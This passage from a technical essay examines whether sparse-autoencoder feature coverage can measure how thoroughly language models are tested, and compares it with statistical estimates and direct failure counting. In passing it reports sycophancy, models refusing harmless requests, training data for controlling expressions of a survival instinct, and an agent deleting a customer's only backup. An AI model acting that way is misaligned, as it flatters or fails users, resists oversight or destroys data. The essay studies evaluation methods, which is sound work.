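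Activating a feature is also only part of writing a test. EPO can succeed by inserting a word that triggers the feature into an otherwise irrelevant sentence. A sentence containing "sorry" might cover a refusal feature, for example, without containing a request the model should refuse. The tester still has to turn the text into a realistic request and decide what a correct answer would be.

Conversely, a feature can stay inactive on text that contains its concept, so a tester may spend effort on a concept the suite already tests. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a feature that an AI agent had selected to represent Portuguese did not activate on several Portuguese texts. A tester can avoid this wasted effort by checking whether existing prompts already contain the concept before writing new ones.

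### Is there an adequacy criterion yet?

No proposal published in 2026 appears to use SAE features explicitly as a test adequacy criterion. Bohacek and colleagues come closest. They suggest using missing concepts to choose benchmarks and write new test items, but they don't set a level of coverage that a suite should reach. *Qwen-Scope* is meant to rank models with fewer questions, and FAC evaluates data by how well a model performs after training on it.

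The explicit coverage criteria of 2026 count things other than sparse-autoencoder features. RACC uses PCA directions, and Ren and colleagues still count neurons. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, 2026) uses a language model's attention to measure how many of a prompt's requirements are covered by tests of the code generated from that prompt. It is a criterion for tests of the generated program, not tests of the language model.

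FAC would be the easiest of the three to adapt. A tester could replace its training data with a test suite and its reference text with examples of what users are likely to ask. The tester would have to fix the list of relevant features, the layer, the threshold and the way of combining tokens before anyone saw the score, because changing any of them afterwards could raise coverage without adding a test.

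## Does covering more sparse-autoencoder features reveal more failures?

No published study appears to have compared test suites of equal size to check whether those that activate more SAE features also reveal more failures. The published results for the three feature-counting methods give only indirect evidence about failures, and they all depend on SAE features being reliable to count.

### Ranking models with fewer questions

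*Qwen-Scope* compares its feature-based redundancy score with one based on test results. The Qwen Team ran 26 versions of a model, saved at different stages of training or trained on different mixtures of data, on 17 benchmarks. They then measured how well random subsets of each benchmark reproduced the full benchmark's ranking of the model versions. A benchmark is redundant by this measure if small subsets give nearly the same ranking. The rank correlation between the two scores was about 0.85. With only 17 benchmarks, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.6 to 0.95.

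Benchmark size could explain part of this correlation, because both scores tend to rise with the number of questions. Suppose 500 random questions are enough to rank the models reliably on any benchmark. That is 38 percent of the 1,319 questions in GSM8K but only 2 percent of the 26,529 in SuperGPQA, so SuperGPQA would look far more redundant. The feature score also rises when a benchmark adds questions faster than it adds new features.

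Size is not the whole explanation. In two examples the Qwen Team gives, GSM8K is more redundant than MMLU-Redux on both scores, although it has fewer than half as many questions, and SuperGPQA has fairly low redundancy despite being large. However, the Qwen Team does not report the correlation with size held constant.

They did make a similar adjustment when they compared pairs of benchmarks, using scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, to account for general ability. Across 28 pairs, benchmarks that shared more features tended to give the models more similar relative scores, with a correlation of 0.684 before the adjustment and 0.755 after it. Since MATH activates 63 percent of GSM8K's features, they suggest that a tester who uses MATH can drop GSM8K and still tell models apart almost as well.

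However, telling models apart is a different goal from finding failures. Suppose a model gets 10 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions wrong because of a single weakness. A random subset of 100 questions will miss all ten about 35 percent of the time. The tester would then not see the weakness, but the ranking would hardly change, because those ten questions affect the model's score by only one percentage point.

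### Concepts that benchmarks leave out

Bohacek and colleagues applied their Competency Gaps method to Llama-3.1-8B and ten benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and social bias. They found 314 concepts, about 1 percent of the dictionary, that were missing from all ten benchmarks. Many concerned the assistant itself, such as explaining its limitations or why it needs more information, and others concerned legal matters such as regulatory compliance. Nine of the ten benchmarks missed at least 30 percent of all concepts, but most of these gaps are harmless because, for example, a mathematics benchmark need not cover football.

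Some of the 314 gaps may be artifacts of the method. It measures activations on each benchmark's input text, so a concept that is active mainly while the assistant is answering could look missing even if the model's answers activate it often.

The study does not report whether the model fails on the missing concepts. One could test this directly by writing equal numbers of questions about missing and well-covered concepts and comparing the model's failure rates.

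Bohacek and colleagues also gave each concept a performance score, the model's average result on the benchmark questions, weighted by how strongly each question activates the concept. Concepts about agreeing with users and helping them scored high, while concepts about politely refusing requests and setting boundaries scored low. The researchers take this as a sign that the method detected a known weakness, sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy. Other low scores matched known difficulties with dates, palindromes and addition.

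This is weaker validation than it may seem. None of the ten benchmarks is designed to grade how a model refuses a request, so a low score for a refusal concept means that the model wrongly answered other questions that activated the concept. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that those questions may have been hard. A dictionary with tens of thousands of concepts will also contain some low-scoring ones that match a known weakness by chance. The performance score can help a tester group failures that a benchmark has already found, but it is undefined for a concept that no question activates.

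### Training on what is missing

Feature activation coverage (FAC) has the highest correlation of the three methods, but it measures the coverage of training data. Li and colleagues compared the FAC of different synthetic datasets with a model's performance after training on them. For detecting toxic requests, the correlation was 0.95, with performance measured by AUPRC, a percentage that is high when a detector finds most toxic requests and raises few false alarms. The table gives the correlations for all the tasks and the number of relevant features missing from the starting data.

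| Task | Missing features | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic requests | 214 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Predicting which answers people prefer | 312 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Controlling sycophancy | 5 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Controlling expressions of a survival instinct | 7 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Following instructions | 2,004 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

The sycophancy and survival results rest on so few features that they say little about coverage in general.

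Li and colleagues used the same number of synthetic examples for every method, so dataset size is unlikely to explain the correlations. They also compared FAC with measures of variety based on the text alone, which the main studies of neuron coverage did not do. For toxicity detection, performance had a correlation of −0.58 with the share of distinct words and 0.57 with how evenly the data used different word pairs. Measures based on text embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, correlated only weakly and inconsistently with performance.

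The next table shows how different ways of choosing the synthetic data affected toxicity detection.

| Target of the synthetic data | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| No synthetic data | 38.97% |
| Underrepresented clusters of hidden states | 45.57% |
| Randomly chosen SAE features | 50.61% |
| Missing SAE features relevant to the task | 62.60% |

Random SAE features account for about half of the total gain. Because the random features did not have to be relevant, the other half may come from choosing missing features or from choosing relevant ones. A comparison with randomly chosen relevant features would separate the two explanations.

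If training on the missing features improves a detector, the detector probably made mistakes on requests that involve those features, and tests written for those features should expose some of the mistakes. But Li and colleagues measured overall performance on 2,853 user requests and did not report whether the original errors were concentrated on the missing features. The gains were also much smaller on reasoning tasks, at 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points on GSM8K and 0 to 1.5 points on a programming benchmark.

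The Qwen Team ran a similar experiment on safety training for Qwen3-8B. They generated data that activated 99.74 percent of a chosen set of safety-related features, then replaced half of the model's safety training data with it.

| Safety training data | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 real examples | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 real, 4,000 synthetic without target features | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
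| 4,000 real, 4,000 synthetic for target features | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |

The entire gain in accuracy came from fewer refusals of harmless requests. Attacks succeeded four percentage points more often, though that difference could be due to chance if the test used only a few hundred prompts. Covering nearly all the target features did not make the model more resistant to attack. The Qwen Team says that feature coverage alone does not guarantee better behavior.

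### Are SAE features reliable units?

A coverage score is reliable only if the SAE features it counts are reliable. Retraining an SAE from a different random start can replace most of its features, and the training settings matter too. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features. A top-k SAE recovered 98.4 percent of them with *k* = 20 but only 23.4 percent with *k* = 50. For a real language model, there is no list of correct features to check against.

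It is also unclear what a complete list of features would be. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, note that Templeton and colleagues considered even their dictionary of 34 million features far from complete but did not define completeness precisely. Full coverage of a dictionary therefore means only that the tests activated every feature in that dictionary.

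Many features are also active too rarely to be practical targets. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) sampled 10,000 features from a million-feature SAE for Gemma-2-2B. Only 2,061 had at least 15 activating examples in 2 million tokens and stayed active when the surrounding text was shortened. A feature that is active on one token in a million has about an 18 percent chance of appearing in 1,000 random 200-token prompts. At the other extreme, one of the ten best-covered concepts in Competency Gaps marks the start of a new conversation or topic, which almost any prompt would activate.

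Even a common feature may miss texts that it should respond to. For each feature they tested, Tian and colleagues gave a language model 15 passages that activated it, asked for ten similar ones and measured how many of those also activated it. Most features did well, but of 1,347 that had scored highly for interpretability, 82 responded to at most half of the new passages and 23 to at most a fifth. Human judges reviewed 62 passages that had failed to activate the intended feature and rated 79 percent of them indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 percent of passages that did activate it. On average, features from larger dictionaries responded to a smaller share of the new passages.

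Low sensitivity harms coverage less than it harms detection, because one activation is enough to cover a feature. If a feature responds at random to a fifth of relevant texts, ten relevant tests have an 89 percent chance of covering it. The problem is more serious when the misses follow a pattern. In feature absorption, a general feature such as "math" stays inactive because a more specific one, such as "algebra", is active. A suite full of algebra questions could then leave "math" uncovered, and adding more algebra questions would not help. For this reason, Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against treating an inactive feature as evidence that the information is absent.

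An SAE also leaves out part of the activation. In *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B explained an average of 77.6 percent of the variance in activations across layers, even on text similar to their training data. Feature coverage doesn't measure the other 22.4 percent. Replacing the activations with the SAEs' reconstructions preserved 98.3 percent of the model's predictive performance by a standard measure, so the features capture most of what the model uses to predict ordinary text. But that average is weak evidence about rare failures, which could depend on the missing part.

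Scores for feature descriptions can also be unreliable. A language model usually writes a description of each feature, and a second model scores how well the description predicts when the feature is active. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, found that these scores depend more on how researchers run the procedure than on the type of SAE. For one common score on a small model, the random choice of example texts accounted for 59 percent of the variance and the type of SAE for less than 7 percent. The ten highest-scoring features from two random samples of texts often overlapped little more than they would by chance. A tester who keeps only well-explained features could therefore get a different list of features to cover each time they run the scoring. The descriptions themselves stayed similar even when their scores changed.

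A feature's label can be wrong even if it is stable. Ronge and colleagues found unexpected activations in SAEs for Llama 3.1, including a coffee feature that activated on coffins. A coverage report would list coffee as tested after a prompt about coffins.

### Random directions and simpler methods

These faults would matter less if SAE features still did better than arbitrary ways of dividing up the activations. *SAE-Audit* (2026) compares them with neurons and with a dictionary of random directions for predicting the outcomes of clinical trials. When predicting whether a trial would be completed, a classifier using SAE features was 7.9 percentage points more accurate than one using neurons, but only 1.8 points more accurate than one using random directions. The confidence interval for the 1.8-point difference ran from −1.2 to 4.9, so SAE features may be no better than random directions for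 this task.

More of the features' names passed a check than names for random directions or neurons did, which matters to a tester who has to read a list of gaps. But the features did not match experts' categories closely. The researchers compared them with 167 attributes that people had marked in the entry requirements of 1,000 trials. For each attribute, they chose the best single feature and measured how well it detected the attribute by F1, which is 1 for perfect detection and falls with both misses and false alarms. The average F1 was 0.399, and only 58 of the 167 attributes had a feature that scored above 0.5. A tester whose checklist contained these attributes would have no single feature to represent most of them.

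The survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues describes similar results elsewhere. When researchers controlled which language a model wrote in, directions taken from its ordinary activations scored 84.5 and SAE features scored 42.3. This is only indirect evidence, because the two methods used different layers and controlling a model is a different task from measuring coverage. In another comparison, SAEs trained on models with random weights had interpretability scores similar to those trained on real models in several settings. Features can therefore look meaningful because of patterns in the text, even when the model has learned nothing.

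In the comparison most similar to coverage testing, Li and colleagues found that synthetic data aimed at random SAE features improved toxicity detection more than data aimed at gaps between clusters of hidden states. This suggests that SAE features are useful topics for synthetic data, even if they describe the model imperfectly.

### A map of gaps without a complete map

Defenders of feature coverage can reply that an incomplete or inexact list of gaps can still be useful. Bohacek and colleagues repeated their analysis 100 times, each time dropping a random 20 percent of the questions, and the concept scores barely changed. The Llama and Gemma dictionaries also revealed similar themes, though not the same concepts. These results are consistent enough to give a tester ideas for new tests, but not to calculate a coverage percentage, which requires a fixed list of concepts.

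A tester can check some of these gaps by reading the benchmark, so a falsely reported gap wastes little time. For example, the method listed compilation and computer security among the least represented concepts in SWE-Bench, a benchmark of programming tasks from 12 software projects. None of those projects is a compiler or a security tool. The method also found that MMLU lacked questions on the Arab Spring and the Cuban Missile Crisis.

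Agreement between SAEs also weakens one argument for using them, that they reveal gaps specific to the model under test. Li and colleagues found that training Qwen2-7B on synthetic data based on Llama's features improved toxicity detection by 1.6 to 5.1 percentage points more than training it on data based on its own features. If another model's features work better, the dictionary may be serving mainly as a long list of topics. It could be compared with a list that a language model writes from a description of the task, which requires no access to activations.

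### Irrelevant gaps and hidden failures

Most uncovered features are irrelevant to the task. Only 4.9 to 34.5 percent of the concepts in the Llama dictionary passed Bohacek and colleagues' relevance check, depending on the benchmark. Filtering helps, and people who checked the features Li and colleagues selected confirmed that 84 to 86 percent were relevant. But a filter can also remove important features. For example, a feature for football slang looks irrelevant to toxicity detection, but it may cause a detector to flag a harmless comment.

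A failure can also involve only covered features. For example, one easy sum covers an addition feature, but the model may still get longer sums wrong. Bohacek and colleagues likewise say that a concept's activation does not imply competence.

In *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen Team looked for features behind endless repetition, a failure in which a model gets stuck producing the same text. They found features whose activation rose sharply when the repetition began, and amplifying them made normal answers repetitive. But the same features were active when the model correctly repeated text at a user's request or copied out the options of a multiple-choice question. If coverage includes activations on generated text, one multiple-choice question could cover the repetition features, and a later test in which the model got stuck repeating itself would add nothing to the score.

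Other failures involve a combination of features. Qwen models sometimes switch into Chinese while answering in another language. After ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B did this in just under 1 percent of its responses. In one case, the Qwen Team traced the switch to a feature for Chinese text. Any ordinary Chinese prompt would activate that feature, and any English prompt would activate features for English. The failure is that the Chinese feature becomes active during an English answer, and counting features individually does not detect that combination.

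Counting pairs of features would record it, but there are too many pairs, as there are with neurons. The features in one layer of Qwen3-8B's dictionary form about 2.1 billion pairs. If 50 features are active at a prompt's last token, the prompt covers 1,225 pairs, so covering them all would take about 1.75 million prompts even if no pair were ever repeated. Most of those pairs would be meaningless, and some may be impossible to activate together. A tester would have to choose the pairs that matter in advance, which is difficult when the aim is to find failures that nobody expects.

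## Could internal coverage tell testers when to stop?

Testers could use a coverage score to decide when to stop only if reaching a set level meant that few failures remained. They would need a known list of items that some input can reach. The score would have to keep rising as long as new tests found new kinds of failure, and uncovered items would have to be more likely than covered ones to involve the remaining failures. Reaching the set level would also have to mean that few failures remained even when testers wrote tests to raise the score.

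Statement coverage in ordinary code meets some of these conditions. Testers can list every statement, although some may be unreachable, and a test can't reveal a fault in a line it doesn't run. The table applies the same conditions to the items researchers have counted inside sequence models.

| Items | Known and reachable? | Room to rise? | Gaps linked to failures? | Easy to raise artificially? |
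|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract states | Yes, if the tester counts only states that the training data reached | Depends on the grid: the same recordings covered 67.9 or 1.7 percent | Only indirect evidence, from individual recordings | Yes: slight noise reaches new states on a fine grid |
| Neurons | Number known, but some may never pass the threshold | Sometimes none: ordinary inputs covered 100 percent of BERT's neurons at a low threshold | Barely: harmless noise raised coverage almost as much as errors did | Yes: altered digits raised coverage while the outputs became less varied |
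| Attention heads | Number known, but the tester sets the range of each statistic | Yes: varied questions covered 19.1 percent of the skewness sections | Untested in suites of equal size | Probably, with longer answers |
| Safety directions | Yes, but only for harms in the calibration set | Sometimes none: the starting suite covered 99 percent on Qwen | Inconsistent: attack prompts often added less than ordinary harmful prompts | Yes: one harmless question covered 14 percent of the pairs |
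| SAE features | Dictionary known, but some features are dead or extremely rare | Yes, in large dictionaries | Untested in suites of equal size | Yes: one inserted word can activate a feature |

The most serious problem is the missing link between coverage and failures. Yan and colleagues showed, by attacking image networks, that a tester could reach the coverage target and still have many failures left to find.

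Counting smaller items lets a coverage score keep rising for longer, but it also makes the target arbitrary. In experiments by Ren and colleagues, 5,000 ordinary inputs covered between 98.7 and 99.6 percent of sections when each neuron's range was divided into ten, and between 87.3 and 93.0 percent when it was divided into 100. The same inputs would therefore meet a 95 percent target with ten sections per neuron but not with 100.

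### When the curve goes flat

Without a natural target, testers can stop at saturation, the point at which further tests add almost no coverage. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (2024) gives the example of stopping when a search finds fewer than ten new branches in 15 minutes. (Fuzzing is automated testing with very large numbers of generated inputs. Greybox fuzzing uses coverage to guide the search, as DeepStellar does, while blackbox fuzzing does not.)

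A coverage curve can look flat while coverage is still rising. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023), in *Reachable Coverage*, examined week-long runs of 11 fuzzers on 32 widely used programs. When they plotted time on a logarithmic scale, they could find a maximum for only one program. For 22 programs, branch coverage rose in a straight line, which means each tenfold increase in testing time added about the same number of branches.

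Suppose a search finds 100 new branches between hours 1 and 10, and another 100 between hours 10 and 100. On an ordinary time axis, the second stretch looks almost flat, but a tester who stopped at hour 10 because progress had slowed would have missed half of these 200 branches.

Liyanage and colleagues also tried seven statistical methods for estimating how many branches a fuzzer could reach. When the true maximum was unknown, all seven predicted maximums that the fuzzers later exceeded. Estimates for SAE features may also be too low, since some features are active on only about one token in a million.

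### Predicting what the next test will add

Ecologists face a similar problem when they survey a forest, because a sample of insects will miss many rare species. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied their statistics to software testing, treating each test as a captured insect and each path through the program as a species. His main hypothesis is that species seen only once or twice provide almost all the available information about unseen species.

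If *n* is the number of tests and f_1 is the number of items that appeared in exactly one test, the Good-Turing estimate is

expected new items in the next test = f_1 / n

For example, suppose 1,000 prompts activate 8,000 SAE features, and 600 of these features appear in only one prompt each. The next prompt should add about 600 / 1,000 = 0.6 new features. If we removed one prompt from the suite and added it back, it would contribute only the features that appear in no other prompt, which average 0.6 per prompt.

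This estimate is much more stable than the time since the latest discovery. Böhme ran a fuzzer on an image library for a week. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared only once, which gives an estimated chance of about 7 in a million that the next input would follow a new path. After 24 hours, the estimate had fallen to about 0.8 in a million. But the latest discovery was 18 minutes old at the first check and only 31 seconds old at the second, so a tester who relied on that figure would have thought discoveries were speeding up.

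The 0.6 in the example is an average number of features. It isn't a 60 percent chance of finding something new, because one prompt can add several features at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, separate three quantities for a test campaign that has found no bugs:

chance that the next test reveals a bug ≤ chance that it covers anything new ≤ expected number of new items

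They estimate the middle quantity as the share of tests that contain at least one item found in no other test. If the 600 features came from 200 prompts, the next prompt has about a 20 percent chance of adding a new feature. If each prompt activates at most 50 features, as in *Qwen-Scope*'s smaller setting, the 600 could have come from between 12 and 600 prompts, so the chance could be between 1.2 and 60 percent.

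The difference is large in real programs. In one 24-hour run on a font library, 425 code blocks had appeared only once, but they fell into 59 groups, each from a single test. The next batch had as many tests as the whole run so far, and 58 of them covered something new. Across eight programs, Lee and Böhme's method had a median error one-fifth that of the Good-Turing estimate. Similarly, a single prompt in a rarely tested language could add hundreds of features that no other prompt activates.

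Estimating the number of items still undiscovered, f_0, also requires f_2, the number that appeared in exactly two tests. For a large suite, a common lower estimate is

f_0 ≈ f_1² / (2 f_2)

If 300 features appeared in exactly two prompts, at least 600 more are probably reachable with prompts of the same kind. The suite has then covered up to 93 percent of the features it could reach, but only 12 percent of a dictionary with 65,536 features. The formula for the number of new items in *m* further tests is

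f_0 × [1 − (1 − f_1 / (n f_0 + f_1))^m]

Another 1,000 prompts should therefore add about 380 features, fewer than the 600 expected at a constant rate. Ecologists normally advise against extrapolating beyond twice the original sample size.

Even these estimates can shift a lot. In Böhme's week-long run, the estimated total was about 6,400 paths after 12 hours and about 5,200 after 24 hours. At 24 hours, the fuzzer displayed path coverage of 97.9 percent, but it had found 5,392 paths by the end of the week, so the true coverage at 24 hours was at most about 94 percent.

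### When testers choose prompts to raise coverage

The calculation assumes that the tester draws every prompt independently from the same source. Coverage-guided search breaks this assumption because each discovery changes which inputs the search tries next. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the standard estimates fall well below the true risk in this case. The chance of finding a particular error rises as the search adapts, so an engineer may need to run the search many times longer than the estimates suggest.

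The same can happen when a person writes the prompts. If five features appeared only once in 1,000 cooking questions, the estimate is 0.005 new features for the next prompt. The tester then reads the list of uncovered features and writes a question about contract law that activates 40 of them. The estimate was reasonable for another cooking question but did not apply to a prompt chosen for its novelty.

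Lee and Böhme describe two kinds of correction that Böhme and colleagues proposed. One counts only items seen since the search last added an input to its queue. The other makes a separate estimate for each input in the queue and weights each estimate by how often the search selects that input. A program that picks prompts at random from a queue could use either method, but neither suits a person who reads a coverage report and invents prompts, because there are no selection probabilities to put in the formula.

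The same problem arises when tests differ from real use. Böhme notes that his statistical claims hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate. A suite of short English questions can reach the point where new prompts add almost no features, even though users who paste in long documents or write in Tamil activate many features the suite missed.

### Why new features are not new failures

*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that if a campaign has exposed no error, the Good-Turing estimate is an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes one. This seems to be what a stopping criterion needs. The bound holds because Böhme's example treats a path that crashes the program as a different species from one that does not, so the first crash is always a new species, even if it follows a familiar path.

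A list of SAE features has no such entry. A model can give a wrong answer while activating only features that the suite has already covered, and the discovery curve then doesn't change. Huang and colleagues' two molecule networks, for example, reached the same coverage but had very different failure rates.

A tester could repair the bound by having every answer judged and adding "failure" to the list of items. If none of the 1,000 prompts caused a failure, the first later prompt to cause one would add a new item, so the failure rate could be no higher than the chance of discovering anything new, about 20 percent in the example. But the 1,000 judged answers alone would give a much tighter bound of about 0.3 percent. Including the features makes the bound looser because most prompts that activate a new feature cause no failure.

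Fuzzing researchers have a good reason to use coverage anyway, because the chance of hitting a bug changes during a coverage-guided search. They therefore cannot bound that chance directly from a long run without crashes. Testers who can sample prompts from real use don't have this problem.

### Counting failures directly

Suppose a tester draws *n* independent prompts from the intended use, judges every answer and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. Setting it equal to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence:

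p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

With 3,000 prompts and no failures, the bound is about 0.1 percent. If one prompt fails, it rises to about 0.16 percent, and if two fail, to about 0.21 percent. The calculation works for any model, including a closed one, and needs no threshold, layer or dictionary. Testers can compare the bound with the risk they are willing to accept.

The bound still depends on the sample and the judge. Thirty paraphrases of each of 100 questions are not 3,000 independent prompts. If the judge misses a fifth of all failures, the bound rises from 0.1 to 0.125 percent. A tester who finds a failure and retrains the model on it needs a new sample to claim the bound, because the model has been adjusted to pass the old one.

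A bound of 0.1 percent is also weak protection against rare but serious failures. At a million prompts a day, it allows up to 1,000 failures a day. If the true failure rate is one in 10,000, a test of 3,000 prompts has a 74 percent chance of finding no failures. Bounding the rate at one in a million would take about three million judged answers.

Testers can learn more from a smaller sample by estimating how close each prompt comes to causing a failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues estimated the probability that a model would respond to a given prompt with a particular harmful behavior. They found that the highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of prompts, which let them forecast behavior for up to about 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. A prompt that produces dangerous instructions once in 10,000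 attempts would almost always pass an ordinary test but would still contribute to the forecast. The method needs output probabilities or repeated sampling, and its forecasts depend on later prompts resembling the tested ones.

Testers can also apply the species approach to failures, treating each kind of failure as a species, because Böhme's framework does not depend on what they count. Suppose 3,000 prompts produce 40 failures, which a person sorts into nine kinds, and three of these kinds occur only once. The next prompt then has about a 3 in 3,000, or 0.1 percent, chance of revealing a new kind of failure. This estimate directly measures whether testing is still finding new problems, which testers hope to learn from a flat coverage curve. However, it depends on how finely the person sorts the failures.

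### What standards ask for

Safety standards for ordinary software set coverage requirements. DO-178C, the main standard for software on aircraft, requires statement coverage where a fault could have major consequences. For more dangerous faults, it adds decision coverage, which requires tests to produce every outcome of each decision. At the highest level, it also requires tests showing that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. ISO 26262, the equivalent for road vehicles, recommends similar measures according to the level of risk. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, supplements it with guidance on AI.

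These rules do not treat coverage as sufficient. Under DO-178C, engineers write tests from the requirements and then check which code the tests did not run. A gap may mean that a test or a requirement is missing, or that the code should not be there. Engineers can investigate these gaps because they can usually trace a line of code to its purpose, which they can rarely do with a neuron.

ISO/IEC (2021) cautioned in a technical report on robustness that validation methods for other software do not always apply directly to neural networks. An earlier report on testing AI systems, TR 29119-11 (ISO/IEC, 2020), lists six coverage measures: neuron, threshold, sign-change, value-change, sign-sign and layer. It has a separate section on how effective they are.

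The Johner Institute, a consultancy, criticized the report for giving each measure only a couple of sentences and not explaining how valid the measures are for different kinds of input or network. It also objected to counting a neuron as active whenever its output is above zero. Some networks use a sigmoid function, whose output is always positive, so they would reach 100 percent coverage with any single input.

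Newer documents put more weight on risk and statistics. Under TS 42119-2, ISO/IEC's specification for testing AI systems (*Artificial intelligence*, 2025), testers are to choose their methods according to the system's risks. Its final draft still has sections on common and specialist coverage measures. Another ISO/IEC draft, 24029-3 (*Artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2025), covers statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks and was out for comment in December 2025.

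### Low coverage as a reason to continue

A more modest use of coverage is easier to defend, in which a low score is a reason to keep testing but a high score is not a reason to stop. A suite cannot have tested behavior it never triggered, but triggering a behavior once does not show that it works properly. In most of Ren and colleagues' comparisons, coverage ranked suites by variety as expected, so an unusually low score can be a sign that a suite is repetitive.

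Most uncovered features are irrelevant to any one task, so the tester needs a sensible comparison. One option is to compare 1,000 test prompts with 1,000 prompts from real users, using the same model, dictionary and threshold. If the user prompts activate 2,500 features that the tests do not, the tester can read the user prompts that activated them and look for subjects the tests missed. The tester then doesn't have to trust the features' names, which can be unreliable because a single feature can respond to unrelated things. Joshi and colleagues show one that was active on both Gaelic festivals and a legal breach.

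Some of the 2,500 features would differ between the two sets by chance, even if both sets came from the same source. Testers could estimate how many by drawing a second sample of 1,000 user prompts. If that sample also misses about 2,400 of the first sample's features, the test suite's gap is not unusually large.

Testers can also check which requirements their tests cover. In an example from Tambon, a prompt asks for a program that returns the average of the integers from *n* to *m*, or −1 if *n* is greater than *m*. The generated program omits the second rule. Two ordinary tests run every line, so code coverage is 100 percent, but neither test covers the −1 requirement, and checking requirements shows the tester this gap. Across two collections of programming tasks, tests guided by requirements revealed 49 and 57 percent of the faults, compared with 18 and 24 percent for tests guided by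 code coverage.

The same idea could help with language models, whose developers often write down how a model should behave. A list of requirements is short enough to read, and every gap in it matters to someone. The list will not include problems that nobody thought of, but comparing internal features might still help with those.

### Conversations, agents and updates

Longer interactions make every stopping rule harder to apply. Ren and colleagues cut off their texts at 128 or 256 tokens, while a conversation can run to many thousands. Averaging over that many tokens would hide almost any single response. If testers take the maximum instead, one long conversation may cover a large share of the items, and the score will reach its ceiling after a few tests.

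Testers who count failures directly also have to count by conversation instead of by turn, because the turns of one conversation are not independent. If they run 100 conversations of 30 turns each and find no failures, they have 3,000 answers but can safely conclude only that fewer than about 3 percent of conversations contain a failure.

For an agent that uses tools, the natural unit of testing is a whole task. If each step independently has a 0.1 percent chance of a serious mistake, the chance of at least one over 100 steps is about 9.5 percent. The outcome also depends on files, websites and permissions outside the model, so two runs can activate the same features and have very different consequences. For example, deleting a temporary file and deleting a customer's only backup may produce almost the same activity inside the model. Running 3,000 realistic tasks can be expensive, but internal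 coverage does not reduce the number needed for the bound.

Model updates also complicate feature coverage. Each dictionary in *Qwen-Scope* belongs to one layer of one model, and 12 of the 14 sets come from base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. After an update, the old dictionary may describe the new activations poorly. A new dictionary would have different features, so 80 percent coverage before the update would not be comparable to 80 percent after it.

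A failure bound also no longer applies when the model changes, but the tester can calculate another by running the new version on prompts not used in its training. Running both versions on the same prompts also shows which answers have become worse.
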